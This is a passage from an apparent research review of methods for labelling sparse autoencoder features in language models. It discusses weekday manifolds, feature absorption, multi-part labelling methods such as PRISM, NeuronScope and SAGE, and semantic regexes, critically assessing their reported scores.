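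Any two latents can be plotted together, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a group forms a single feature. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are either independent, with $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds that each have their own direction would be an example of parts that are never active together. The circle of weekdays is not reducible, because its two coordinates depend on each other and both are usually needed.

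The team also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 29. They then moved the model's state to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the state at that token with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole state did, so the circle carries most of the information about the day that the model uses here. GPT-2 has similar circles but got only 8 of the 49 right, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

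Such groups may be uncommon. The circles for days, months and years ranked between 9th and 28th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, and Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret. They don't know whether such structures are rare, usually have more than two dimensions, or are hard to find with their method.

Later work suggests that SAEs often split up such quantities. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in a post on latents that fire together, point out that SAEs tend to learn one latent per case, such as each weekday, where the model itself might combine more general parts. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, built features directly from groups of neurons and found something like this combination. The features for different weekdays share a core set of neurons, and each also has some of its own.

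Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and examined the curved structures that represent quantities such as years, colours and temperature. A few latents could in principle have reproduced each structure, but reconstruction kept improving as the team added many more, each covering a small stretch of it. They argue that someone who inspects one of these latents alone may find no meaning in it, or a false one.

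Their results on calendar years are more encouraging for short labels. Most of the SAEs had some latents that track a year's last digit, firing on every tenth year, and others that carry information about the decade. "Years ending in 3" and "the 1980s" are both good labels, and together they pick out 1983. But they omit that the model places 1983 next to 1984.

A catalogue could list such latents as a group, but finding the groups is difficult. Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that fire together, or avoid each other, more than their individual frequencies would explain. For latents $i$ and $j$, let $s_i$ and $s_j$ be 1 if the latent is active and −1 if it isn't. The method fits

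$$\log p(s) = C + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive latents, $C$ is a constant, $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed a new one for measurement error in scientific texts. Similar decoder directions, the clue that Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate the known groups. Bhalla and colleagues consider their own method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things confuse it.

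### Whether a feature has a meaning on its own

Grindrod concludes that present SAE features are poor candidates for the basic parts from which a model builds the meanings of words. An SAE has a fixed number of directions, and an explainer labels each one separately, which produces a "flat dictionary" that shows little about how the features relate to each other. Grindrod thinks this procedure suggests atomism, the view that each unit has its meaning independently of the others. Grindrod instead defends holism, on which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, and argues that features should belong to the same network of similarities as words.

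Absorption supports the complaint about flat dictionaries, because a short and exact description of latent 6510 has to mention the latents that fire in its place on some words. Latent 6510 can still have a meaning of its own. In a JumpReLU SAE, the type in Gemma Scope, a latent's activation depends only on the model's state and that latent's own weights and threshold, so someone could list every word on which latent 6510 fires without mentioning another latent. Mentioning the others keeps the description short and explains why latent 6510 doesn't fire on particular words.

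A latent's effect on the model depends on other latents, because later layers combine them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measured this in a small model that writes children's stories. At every neuron in one layer, the researchers kept only the crosscoder feature with the largest contribution and deleted the rest. In a standard crosscoder, this kept about 10% of the performance that the full set of features had recovered. In a crosscoder trained with a penalty on such interactions, it kept 63%. Descriptions of each feature's effect in isolation are therefore very incomplete for ordinary dictionaries, but much of the dependence between features comes from how the dictionary was trained.

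Grindrod's evidence about the content of features is weaker. It comes mainly from reading 50 labels, which seem too specific to describe basic units of meaning. But after looking at the examples for latent 3663, Grindrod judged its machine-written label to be partly wrong, and labels from similar pipelines may have similar errors.

Grindrod also needs the features to be countable, so that they can form a network, and argues that there is probably nothing meaningful halfway between the directions for salt and air conditioning. That is plausible for salt, but the weekdays, which lie on a circle, are an exception. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lies on the Tuesday side of Monday, and "very early on Monday" on the Sunday side. Grindrod allows for some continuous meanings, such as the threshold for "tall", so the weekday finding limits the argument without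 refuting it.

### Better dictionaries

The features in these cases may be complicated because the dictionaries are bad, and a better dictionary might have features with simple labels, but making dictionaries larger isn't enough. Leask and colleagues found that latents in a larger SAE often break down into latents from a smaller one, and Grindrod illustrates why. A small SAE might have latents for red, blue, green, circle and square, and need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can use a single latent instead by having one for each of the six combinations. Each label is still short, but ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 labels instead of 20.

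Changing the design helps more. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced the Matryoshka SAE in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It contains several nested dictionaries, and each has to reconstruct the model's state without the latents outside it, so the smallest has to keep general latents that work everywhere. On artificial data, this avoided the absorption that occurred in a standard SAE. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that the design also greatly reduces absorption in Gemma 2 2B, but doesn't ensure that different training runs find the same useful features.

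*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a hierarchical SAE that makes the relations between latents explicit. It trains four dictionaries of increasing size and assigns most latents a parent in the next smaller one. Training then encourages each parent to match the sum of its children. In one tree, a latent for time has children for daily and longer timescales. The daily latent has children for "today" and "tonight", for "day", and for parts of the day. The table compares the hierarchical SAE with standard SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Higher scores are better in every column, so a high absorption score means little absorption.

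| Latents | Absorption score, standard | Absorption score, hierarchical | Label score, standard | Label score, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| 4,096 | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.829 | 0.814 |
| 8,192 | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
| 16,384 | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.861 | 0.869 |

The hierarchy clearly reduces absorption in the two larger dictionaries, but the label scores differ by only 0.008, half the difference that Chanin's later audit treated as reliable for a single comparison. In the standard SAEs, label scores even rise as absorption gets worse, as one would expect from a test that hardly penalises labels for being too broad. Label scores therefore can't establish whether a new dictionary has simpler features.

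Absorption hasn't disappeared either. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a parent sometimes stays at zero when its child fires, and that the labels in their trees oversimplify what the latents do. The stricter Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues prevents a child from firing unless its parent does, but it only roughly matches Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, and many of its latents never fire. Latent 1343, with its time words and party names, comes from one of these SAEs.

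For quantities such as weekdays and years, the reply has less support so far. Bhalla and colleagues tested five designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found the same fragmentation across them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. An SAE can slightly reduce its training error by covering a curved structure with more latents, and may learn fewer of the rarer features as a result. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also reports a negative result, but cautions that it doesn't prove recovery is impossible, because sparse coding could in principle recover features that trained SAEs miss.

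Bhalla and colleagues want future methods to treat whole geometric structures as units. A unit for weekdays might then have the label "the day of the week, as a position on a circle". This one short sentence includes the order of the days, which separate labels for each day leave out.

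## Descriptions made of several parts

The description of a feature that fires on time words and on party names needs at least two phrases, but researchers usually prompt the explainer for only one. Several newer methods allow more, with some listing the separate things a feature responds to and others describing both what triggers a feature and what it makes the model more likely to write.

### Five labels for every feature

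*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents PRISM, a method that always writes five labels for each feature. It runs 512-token excerpts of web text through the model, averages the feature's activation over each excerpt, and samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1%. A separate network converts each excerpt into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts the excerpts into five groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro labels each group from its 20 strongest excerpts.

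One neuron in GPT-2 XL shows why a description with several parts might help. OpenAI had listed it as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods" and "Personal experiences or opinions", which have little in common.

To score a label, Gemini writes ten texts that contain the concept. The AUC here compares the feature's average activation on these texts with its average activation on 1,000 random ones. The team tested about 60 features in each of four models. For GPT-2 XL, the single labels in the table come from OpenAI's 2023 pipeline. For the other models, they come from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), which also gave its explainer evidence about how each feature affects the output.

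| Features | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL counts only the best of PRISM's five labels, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. As a control, the team gave neurons labels written for other neurons. The average AUC fell to 0.52, but the best of five still reached 0.65, which is as well as OpenAI's single label did for the right neuron.

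Chance alone explains much of this. With ten texts per label, the AUC of a worthless label varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{10 + 1000 + 1}{12 \times 10 \times 1000}} \approx 0.09$$

and the highest of five such scores averages about 0.61. A fairer procedure would choose the best label using one set of texts and score it on another, or give the older method five attempts as well.

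PRISM's labels contain information about their features. The best of five scores 0.20 higher than the best of five reassigned labels, and the average label scores 0.13 higher than the average reassigned one. But a typical PRISM label is only about as accurate as OpenAI's, even though a newer model wrote it. The test may also favour PRISM slightly, because it measures average activation over a text, and PRISM selects its excerpts by the same measure while OpenAI's pipeline does not.

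A more serious problem is that the test doesn't measure whether the five labels together cover the feature. It measures whether texts that fit a label activate the feature, so a label that names only one of five concepts can get a perfect score. The main argument for using several labels is that one label misses too many of the feature's firings, and the test doesn't count those misses.

On SAE latents, PRISM shows no gain even with five attempts. This could mean that latents have fewer separate meanings than neurons, but the test is also poorly suited to them. The paper's formula for AUC gives no credit for ties, so a latent that stays at zero on both texts counts as a failure when it should count as half a success. If the code follows the formula, this could explain why the average label for Gemma's latents scored 0.43, worse than guessing. The team concludes that descriptions of neurons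 are more reliable than those of SAE latents, which is hard to accept on the basis of this test.

PRISM also uses the five labels to measure how polysemantic a feature is, taking less similar labels as a sign of more meanings. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron's five labels were often about as dissimilar as five random ones. This may be because Llama's neurons respond to a wide variety of things, but the labels could also be wrong, since they scored only 0.52 on average and five wrong labels would be dissimilar too.

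### Letting the number of parts vary

A fixed number of labels is too many for some features and too few for others. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) lets the number vary by neuron. GPT-4o first drafts broad explanations that include every plausible pattern in the top-activating examples. It then splits the drafts into separate conditions, each written as a sentence that begins with words like "This neuron activates when". A clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each remaining sentence in up to five rounds. In each round, it proposes eight versions, and a simulator picks the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

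Descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had about five parts on average, compared with two to two and a half for neurons in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The team chose the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, so typical neurons may need fewer parts.

NeuronScope's rewriting step raised the simulation score by 0.05 to 0.10 in all 12 layers tested, for example from 0.600 to 0.663 in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. The baseline was NeuronScope without that step, which produces the same number of parts, so the experiment shows that rewriting helps but doesn't test whether several parts are better than one. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper describes using the same held-out score both to choose between versions and to report results.

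An appendix to the NeuronScope paper compares the method with a 2024 pipeline from the research group Transluce, which writes one description per neuron. It prints both methods' descriptions for five Llama neurons but gives no scores, and NeuronScope's aren't clearly better. For one neuron, Transluce's description covers American towns such as Corvallis, Stillwater and Rolla, often in texts about their universities. NeuronScope's description has three parts: the word "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and any town in the world. The last part includes the other two, so the full list is much broader than Transluce's description. For another neuron, one of NeuronScope's parts is the word "combo" when it refers to pairing "rabadon and void staff", which probably describes one or two excerpts about a video game.

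The number of parts also depends on what the explainer writes, since the algorithm groups GPT-4o's sentences without using the excerpts themselves. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, the drafts produced 16 conditions, which became six final parts. Three of the six overlap, since they all concern the "#" sign or the start of a comment in code. GPT-4o's first draft gave words such as "Calculate" and "Compute" as the neuron's main pattern, but these words appear in none of the final parts.

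### Testing several hypotheses

Another approach is to treat the parts as hypotheses and discard those that fail. Ma and colleagues, who introduced the close negatives discussed earlier, split each explanation into separate components and use an explainer that refines its explanations repeatedly in a tree. They report that both changes improve explanations of SAE latents. With separate components, a counterexample can count against just one of them. If "time words" is right and "place names" is wrong, an explainer can delete the second, whereas a single sentence covering both would need rewriting.

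*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by running new experiments on the feature. GPT-5 reads ten top-activating examples and writes several hypotheses, including at least one about what should leave the feature inactive. It tests each hypothesis by writing a sentence, running that sentence through the model under study and checking the feature's activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or tries another sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one description.

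The comparison is better controlled than PRISM's because GPT-5 also wrote the baseline's single-pass labels, using the same examples. The table averages the results over four layers of each model, with ten features per layer. A sentence written from the description counts as a success if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the ten original examples.

| Model | Successful sentences, single-pass label | Successful sentences, SAGE | Simulation score, single-pass label | Simulation score, SAGE |
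|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17% | 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 72% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE roughly doubles the share of successful sentences but improves the simulation score much less. One reason may be that a narrow description can score well on the first measure. Knowing one reliable trigger is enough to activate a feature, but predicting its activations requires knowing all of its triggers.

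The gains seem to come more from the experiments than from having several parts. The single-pass label for one Qwen3-4B feature was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature stayed inactive when SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the final description is essentially the contraction "can't". For a Gemma 2 2B latent that fires on thread locks in program code, SAGE added that ordinary uses of the word "lock" don't activate it. Both corrections fit into one sentence, so the explainer had missed a better label.

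Starting with more hypotheses made little difference. The simulation score was 0.648 with five hypotheses, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. The paper gives both four and ten as its default number. With ten hypotheses, each round of testing used about 26,500 tokens, roughly 27 times as many as EleutherAI's pipeline uses for a whole explanation.

Training the explainer better can produce similar corrections. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a latent that Neuronpedia describes as responding to third-person singular verbs, but texts based on that description didn't activate it. The trained explainer found that the latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, which is a shorter and more precise label.

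### What triggers a feature and what it promotes

Even a complete list of triggers describes only when a feature fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a description should also cover the feature's effect on the output. In their main example, a feature fires on text about business and competition and raises the probability of words about war. Neither the triggers nor the effect is a good description alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

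Gur-Arieh and colleagues find the output half in two ways. VocabProj takes the feature's direction, $v$, and treats it as if it were the model's final state:

$$s = W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

Here LayerNorm is the rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to predict the next token, and $s$ is the resulting list of token scores. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange instead runs 32 short random texts through the model, sets the feature to a high value and records which tokens' scores change most. For Gemma 2 2B, both methods need less than a hundredth of the computation of searching even a small corpus for top-activating examples.

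The team then tests each description in two ways. In the input test, Gemini writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, the team steers the model with the feature and with two randomly chosen ones. A judge reads the description and has to pick the texts produced by steering with the described feature. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

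The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with margins of error up to three points. The SAEs cover either the model's states or the outputs of its feed-forward networks.

| Description based on | Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward: input | output | GPT-2 small, states: input | output | GPT-2 small, feed-forward: input | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56 | 50 | 44 | 44 | 40 | 34 |
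| VocabProj | 20 | 48 | 24 | 43 | 6 | 38 |
| TokenChange | 25 | 53 | 25 | 43 | 6 | 37 |
| All three kinds of evidence, one description | 63 | 52 | 60 | 47 | 50 | 37 |
| Three separate descriptions joined together | 39 | 56 | 42 | 47 | 24 | 37 |

Giving the explainer all the evidence at once mainly improves results on the input test, which is surprising because the extra evidence concerns outputs. The likely reason is that many features promote the same sort of words that activate them, so the output tokens also help identify what activates the feature. On the output test, the combined description is about as good as the description from the best single source for these SAEs. The team reports larger gains for Gemma 2, of 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

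The last two rows also give the best available evidence about format. Both use the same three kinds of evidence, but in one the explainer combines them into a sentence or two stating what triggers the feature and what it does, while the other gives three descriptions in a row. The combined description does far worse on the input test, and clearly worse than a description from examples alone for two of the three SAEs. Gemini probably wrote some of the test sentences about words that the feature promotes, and those words need not activate it.

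Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description helps on the input test because it gives Gemini more chances to include a trigger, while a concise one is easier to match to steered text. This explanation is hard to reconcile with these results, since three joined descriptions should normally be longer than one. A simpler explanation is that a list hurts when it doesn't show which part is the trigger and which is the effect.

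To see how often the two halves differ, the team compared descriptions from examples with descriptions from VocabProj for 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B. In 41% of cases the two were similar, so the second half added little. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the VocabProj description was a more general version of the one from examples. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it probably understates how often one half is wrong.

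The output half can be most useful where a latent has no examples, because an ordinary pipeline then has nothing to label. The team took 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that had never fired on Neuronpedia's texts, and built about 1,600 prompts for each from the tokens it promotes or suppresses and from descriptions of them. Of the latents for the model's states, 62% activated on at least one prompt, but only 9% of those for its feed-forward outputs did. With so many prompts per latent, some of these activations may be weak evidence of what the latent is for.

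The method can only find effects that show up as particular words, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that it may work poorly on features for position. It should work better on the dense latents for initial letters.

### Descriptions read from the weights

Two more recent methods derive both halves of a description from the model's learned weights. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) study transcoders, which are related to SAEs but reproduce the outputs of feed-forward networks. Their WeightLens method finds tokens whose embeddings align unusually well with a feature's input direction, and adds tokens that activate earlier-layer features strongly connected to it. It then runs each candidate through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. The description is a list of these words, optionally followed by the words the feature promotes, and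 doesn't need a language model to write it. They report that WeightLens matches or beats existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It doesn't work for features that depend on context.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used similar calculations to estimate how many latents have a clear meaning on the input and output sides. They counted a latent as clear if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B were clear on the output side. In Llama 3.1 8B, that share rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last, while the share that were clear on the input side showed the opposite trend. The exact shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspection,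 but moderate changes to the cut-offs barely affected the trends.

If these trends are right, many of Llama's latents have only one part, the trigger or the effect, that is easy to describe. A prompt that demands both would push the explainer to invent the other part, so it would be better to let the explainer leave that part blank.

Liu and Deng also found effects that neither half of such a description covers. Models use attention to move information from one token to another, and some latents mainly change which tokens the next layer attends to. Deleting a latent identified from the weights as directing attention from its own token changed that attention at least 43 times as much, in the median pair, as deleting a comparable latent. For latents that attract attention from later tokens, the ratio was at least 9. One of these might be described as "makes later tokens attend to this one",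 which names neither a trigger nor a word that the latent promotes. That description is still one short sentence, but an explainer couldn't get it from highlighted excerpts.

### What the extra length costs

NeuronScope's final description of neuron 8893 is about 145 words long, seven times the limit in the crosscoder prompt. Much of it is padding. The 20-word description "Symbols such as # and + in code, especially at the start of a comment, and broken or unfinished code" keeps most of the content. Descriptions with several parts don't have to be long, but the methods that produce them do little to make the explainer write briefly.

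A reader also has to know how the parts combine. PRISM's five labels and NeuronScope's conditions are alternatives, so any one is enough to activate the feature. Neither method assigns weights to its parts, unlike the weighted sums that Oikarinen and Weng fit to image neurons. PRISM couldn't easily assign weights because it samples only the top 1% of activations. With samples from the lowest quarter instead, the best of its five labels scored 0.69, about the same as labels for randomly grouped sentences.

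Ordinary detection tests are biased towards long lists. Under the detection score formula given earlier, an extra part raises the score whenever it newly covers a larger share of the feature's firings than of other excerpts. Suppose a feature fires on one excerpt in 1,000, and an extra part covers another 2% of the feature's firings but also another 1% of all other excerpts. The score rises by 0.005, even though in ordinary text the new part would be wrong about 500 times for every time it was right.

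Tests that generate texts from a description have the opposite bias, because they favor descriptions that name a single reliable trigger. A fair comparison of a list with a single sentence would therefore use both kinds of test, with the same explainer, evidence and number of words for each. The experiments on PRISM, NeuronScope and SAGE don't include such a comparison.

### One meaning or several

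A list may also be a sign that the feature is a badly chosen unit. Meng and colleagues treat it as a warning when they select training labels for SAEVerbalizer. Their filter accepts a comma-separated list only if the terms describe "one unified local property". This rule is sensible for choosing clean training data, but it relies on a language model to recognize what the terms have in common.

SAGE describes a feature in layer 3 of Qwen3-4B as having two parts, the word "amnesty" and a group of words that includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster". The words have no meaning in common, but they look alike, with an "m" followed by "st". The list fits either a feature that combines several unrelated words or one that follows a single rule about spelling or tokens that nobody has found.

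Golimblevskaia and colleagues offer a better way to decide what counts as a separate part. PRISM groups excerpts by their content, whereas their CircuitLens method groups them by what made the feature fire. For each excerpt, it records the set of earlier features and attention connections that contributed most to the activation. It then measures how much the sets for two excerpts, $S_A$ and $S_B$, overlap:

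$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

Excerpts form a group if similar sets of earlier features caused their activations, and the number of groups isn't fixed in advance. An excerpt about cooking and one about law would belong together if the same earlier features caused both activations. An explainer describes each group and then merges the descriptions into one. If "amnesty" and "hamstring" activated the Qwen feature through the same earlier features, that would be good evidence that a single rule explains both.

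If a neuron's description is a list of unrelated parts, that usually means the neuron is the wrong unit for finding concepts. The list can still be the right description for someone who plans to delete or change the neuron, because the change will affect everything on the list. Researchers train an SAE's dictionary to separate concepts, however, so if one of its latents needs five unrelated phrases, they have reason to try another dictionary before writing a longer description.

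Even a long list can arguably be treated as one meaning, because a latent adds the same direction to the model's state whichever part of the list triggers it, and only the strength varies. Later layers can't use the latent alone to distinguish a mention of an amnesty from a mention of a hamstring, although the rest of the state may contain that information. A description could reflect this by giving the latent's effect first and then listing its causes, but if the effect has no short description either, the reader is left with only the list.

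## Descriptions written in a formal language or as a program

Researchers described neurons with formulas before they had language models write labels. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas took about 1,100 concepts that people had marked in photographs and joined them with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search starts with single concepts, adds one concept at a time and keeps only the ten best formulas at each step. Raising the maximum length of a formula from one concept to ten raised the average overlap between formula and neuron (the IoU) from 0.059 to 0.099. One neuron whose best single concept was "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Another neuron got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", because all three have vertical rails. Nobody had marked rails in the photographs, so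 no formula could include them, although the English phrase "vertical rails" is enough. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that a search that keeps only some formulas at each step can miss the best one. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to mark the concepts, so users can add the ones they need.

### Semantic regexes

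Boggust, Ren and colleagues designed a formal language for text features in *Semantic Regexes*. The name comes from regular expressions, or regexes, the patterns that programmers use to search text. The team read through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and extended the language until it could describe all of them. It has three building blocks:

| Building block | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
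| `[:lexeme color:]` | any form of the word, such as "colors" or "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | anything in the category, such as "red" or "blue" |

Two blocks written side by side form a sequence, so the first must come directly before the second. A vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes the block before it optional. For example, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy". A context restricts a pattern to texts on some subject, so `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches the colour in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies". In this notation, the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" is

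`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

The next table translates three of the paper's own examples.

| In words | As a semantic regex |
|---|---|
| a time of day followed by "p.m." | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` |
| "expected to" and its variants | `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` |
| the length of a prison sentence | `@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])` |

The last pattern matches "spent four years behind bars" but not "spent four years living in California".

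Boggust and colleagues produced the descriptions by giving GPT-4o-mini a short definition of the language, four worked examples and the ten excerpts that activated the feature most strongly. GPT-4o-mini also scored the results.

### Accuracy, length and consistency

The team compared semantic regexes with two kinds of ordinary label, one based on OpenAI's 2023 prompt and one on EleutherAI's. They used 100 latents per layer from one SAE for GPT-2 small and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They used four scores besides detection and fuzzing. Responsiveness and purity, like detection and fuzzing, test how well the scorer can match excerpts to a description. Clarity tests whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than random texts do. Faithfulness tests whether the description fits what the model writes when steered with the feature.

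EleutherAI's prompt was the stronger competitor. Each pair of columns gives the prompt's average score first, then the average for semantic regexes.

| Score | GPT-2: label | regex | Gemma, 16,000: label | regex | Gemma, 65,000: label | regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
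| Responsiveness | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as ordinary language. However, they tested whether the regexes were worse by less than a margin of 5%, and could show this in only five of 18 comparisons: clarity with all three SAEs, detection with GPT-2, and responsiveness with the larger Gemma SAE. The regexes have the lower average in 17 of the 18. The regexes beat the labels from OpenAI's older prompt on clarity with all three SAEs, and on several other scores with two of them.

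GPT-4o-mini may have written or interpreted the regexes badly, since it was trained on an enormous amount of English but was given only half a page on this language. The lower scores therefore don't show that the notation can express less. The gap remained, however, when a stronger model, GPT-4o, did both jobs on 520 GPT-2 latents, with purity of 0.74 for the regexes and 0.86 for EleutherAI's labels. The two methods also differed in more than format. EleutherAI's prompt had 20 excerpts instead of ten, and highlighted only tokens above 60% of the feature's maximum activation instead of 30%.

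The regexes have a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for labels from EleutherAI's prompt and 55 for labels from OpenAI's. The notation itself is not much shorter than English, since `[:symbol on:]` and "the word 'on'" both have 13 characters. The regexes are shorter mostly because they leave out padding. For a feature that fires on the digits "54", the regex was `[:symbol 54:]`, while an ordinary label added that the digits may indicate a year, a time or some other number connected with events.

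Semantic regexes are also more consistent. The team described the same latents five times, each time from a different random sample of excerpts. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for OpenAI's prompt and 0% for EleutherAI's. The test counts a paraphrase as a different description, which puts long sentences at a disadvantage, but identical wording does make duplicates easier to find in a catalogue. For example, two latents in different layers both got `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, while their ordinary labels were worded differently. But different features may also get the same description, as happened with the label "plural nouns" in McCann's collection.

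Researchers can also count the parts of each description written in a formal language. In samples of 1,000 latents per layer, the average number of parts rose from early layers to late ones. Lexemes became less common, and fields, the most abstract of the three blocks, became more common. This agrees with other evidence that later layers represent more complex things. But the count measures the description, not the feature, so a feature also looks complex when the explainer mistakenly lists a dozen unrelated words.

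### A study with human readers

Boggust and colleagues also tested 24 people from their own organisation who work with language models. Each person read three ordinary labels and three semantic regexes, all for different features. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers ran all four phrases through GPT-2 and subtracted the activation on the near miss from the highest activation on the other three. A large difference means the person understood where the feature stops firing.

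People did as well or better with the regexes on 9 of the 12 features. This is weak evidence that the notation is better in general, because only six people saw each feature in each format. Even if the formats were equally good and ties were impossible, one or the other would do better on at least 9 features about 15% of the time. The study also used only features that both formats described accurately, so it measures how well each format communicates a correct description, not how often a typical regex is correct.

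The individual answers are more informative than the total. The ordinary label for the "expected to" feature also described the phrase as indicating anticipation about future events. One reader therefore wrote, as a near miss, a sentence about not knowing what the phrase "expected to" means, but it activated the feature strongly. For the feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the regex wrote "p.m.", while one reader of the ordinary label took it to mean any time in the evening.

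The regexes did much worse on two features. One fires on days of the week within full sentences, and its regex was `[:field days of the week:]`. Many readers wrote only "Monday", which activated the feature weakly. The ordinary label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases, although it doesn't mention sentences either.

Huang and colleagues had worried that people would need special training to read a formal language. These readers managed with a short explanation and one example, and had more questions about the ordinary labels than about the formal ones. But they were all AI experts, and many had probably used regular expressions before.

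### What the notation leaves out

Semantic regexes have no operator for "not", unlike the logical formulas Mu and Andreas used, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The rule for latent 6510, words that start with S except "short" and some others, therefore has no direct translation. The notation also can't express that a feature responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another. In principle, a field can contain any phrase, including "words that start with S, except 'short'", but the result is just an ordinary label in brackets.

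This points to a more basic limit, which is that readers must still rely on their judgement of ordinary words to decide what belongs in a field or a context. Like a label for pizza, `[:field pizza:]` leaves it unclear whether toppings count. One feature fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader of its regex, `[:field musician:]`, would wrongly expect "guitarist" to activate it too. Symbols are more exact, but the language doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also covers "Fruit".

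Polysemantic features are also hard to describe in this notation. It can handle a simple case such as `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, but for more complicated features, GPT-4o-mini produced long alternations of words and punctuation marks within a context called "syntax", which don't explain the feature. Boggust and colleagues suggest combining the notation with methods that first separate a feature's meanings, as PRISM tries to do.

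GPT-4o-mini also made grammatical errors when writing and reading the notation. Its instructions may have contributed, since one of their four worked examples leaves out a colon that the definition of a context requires.

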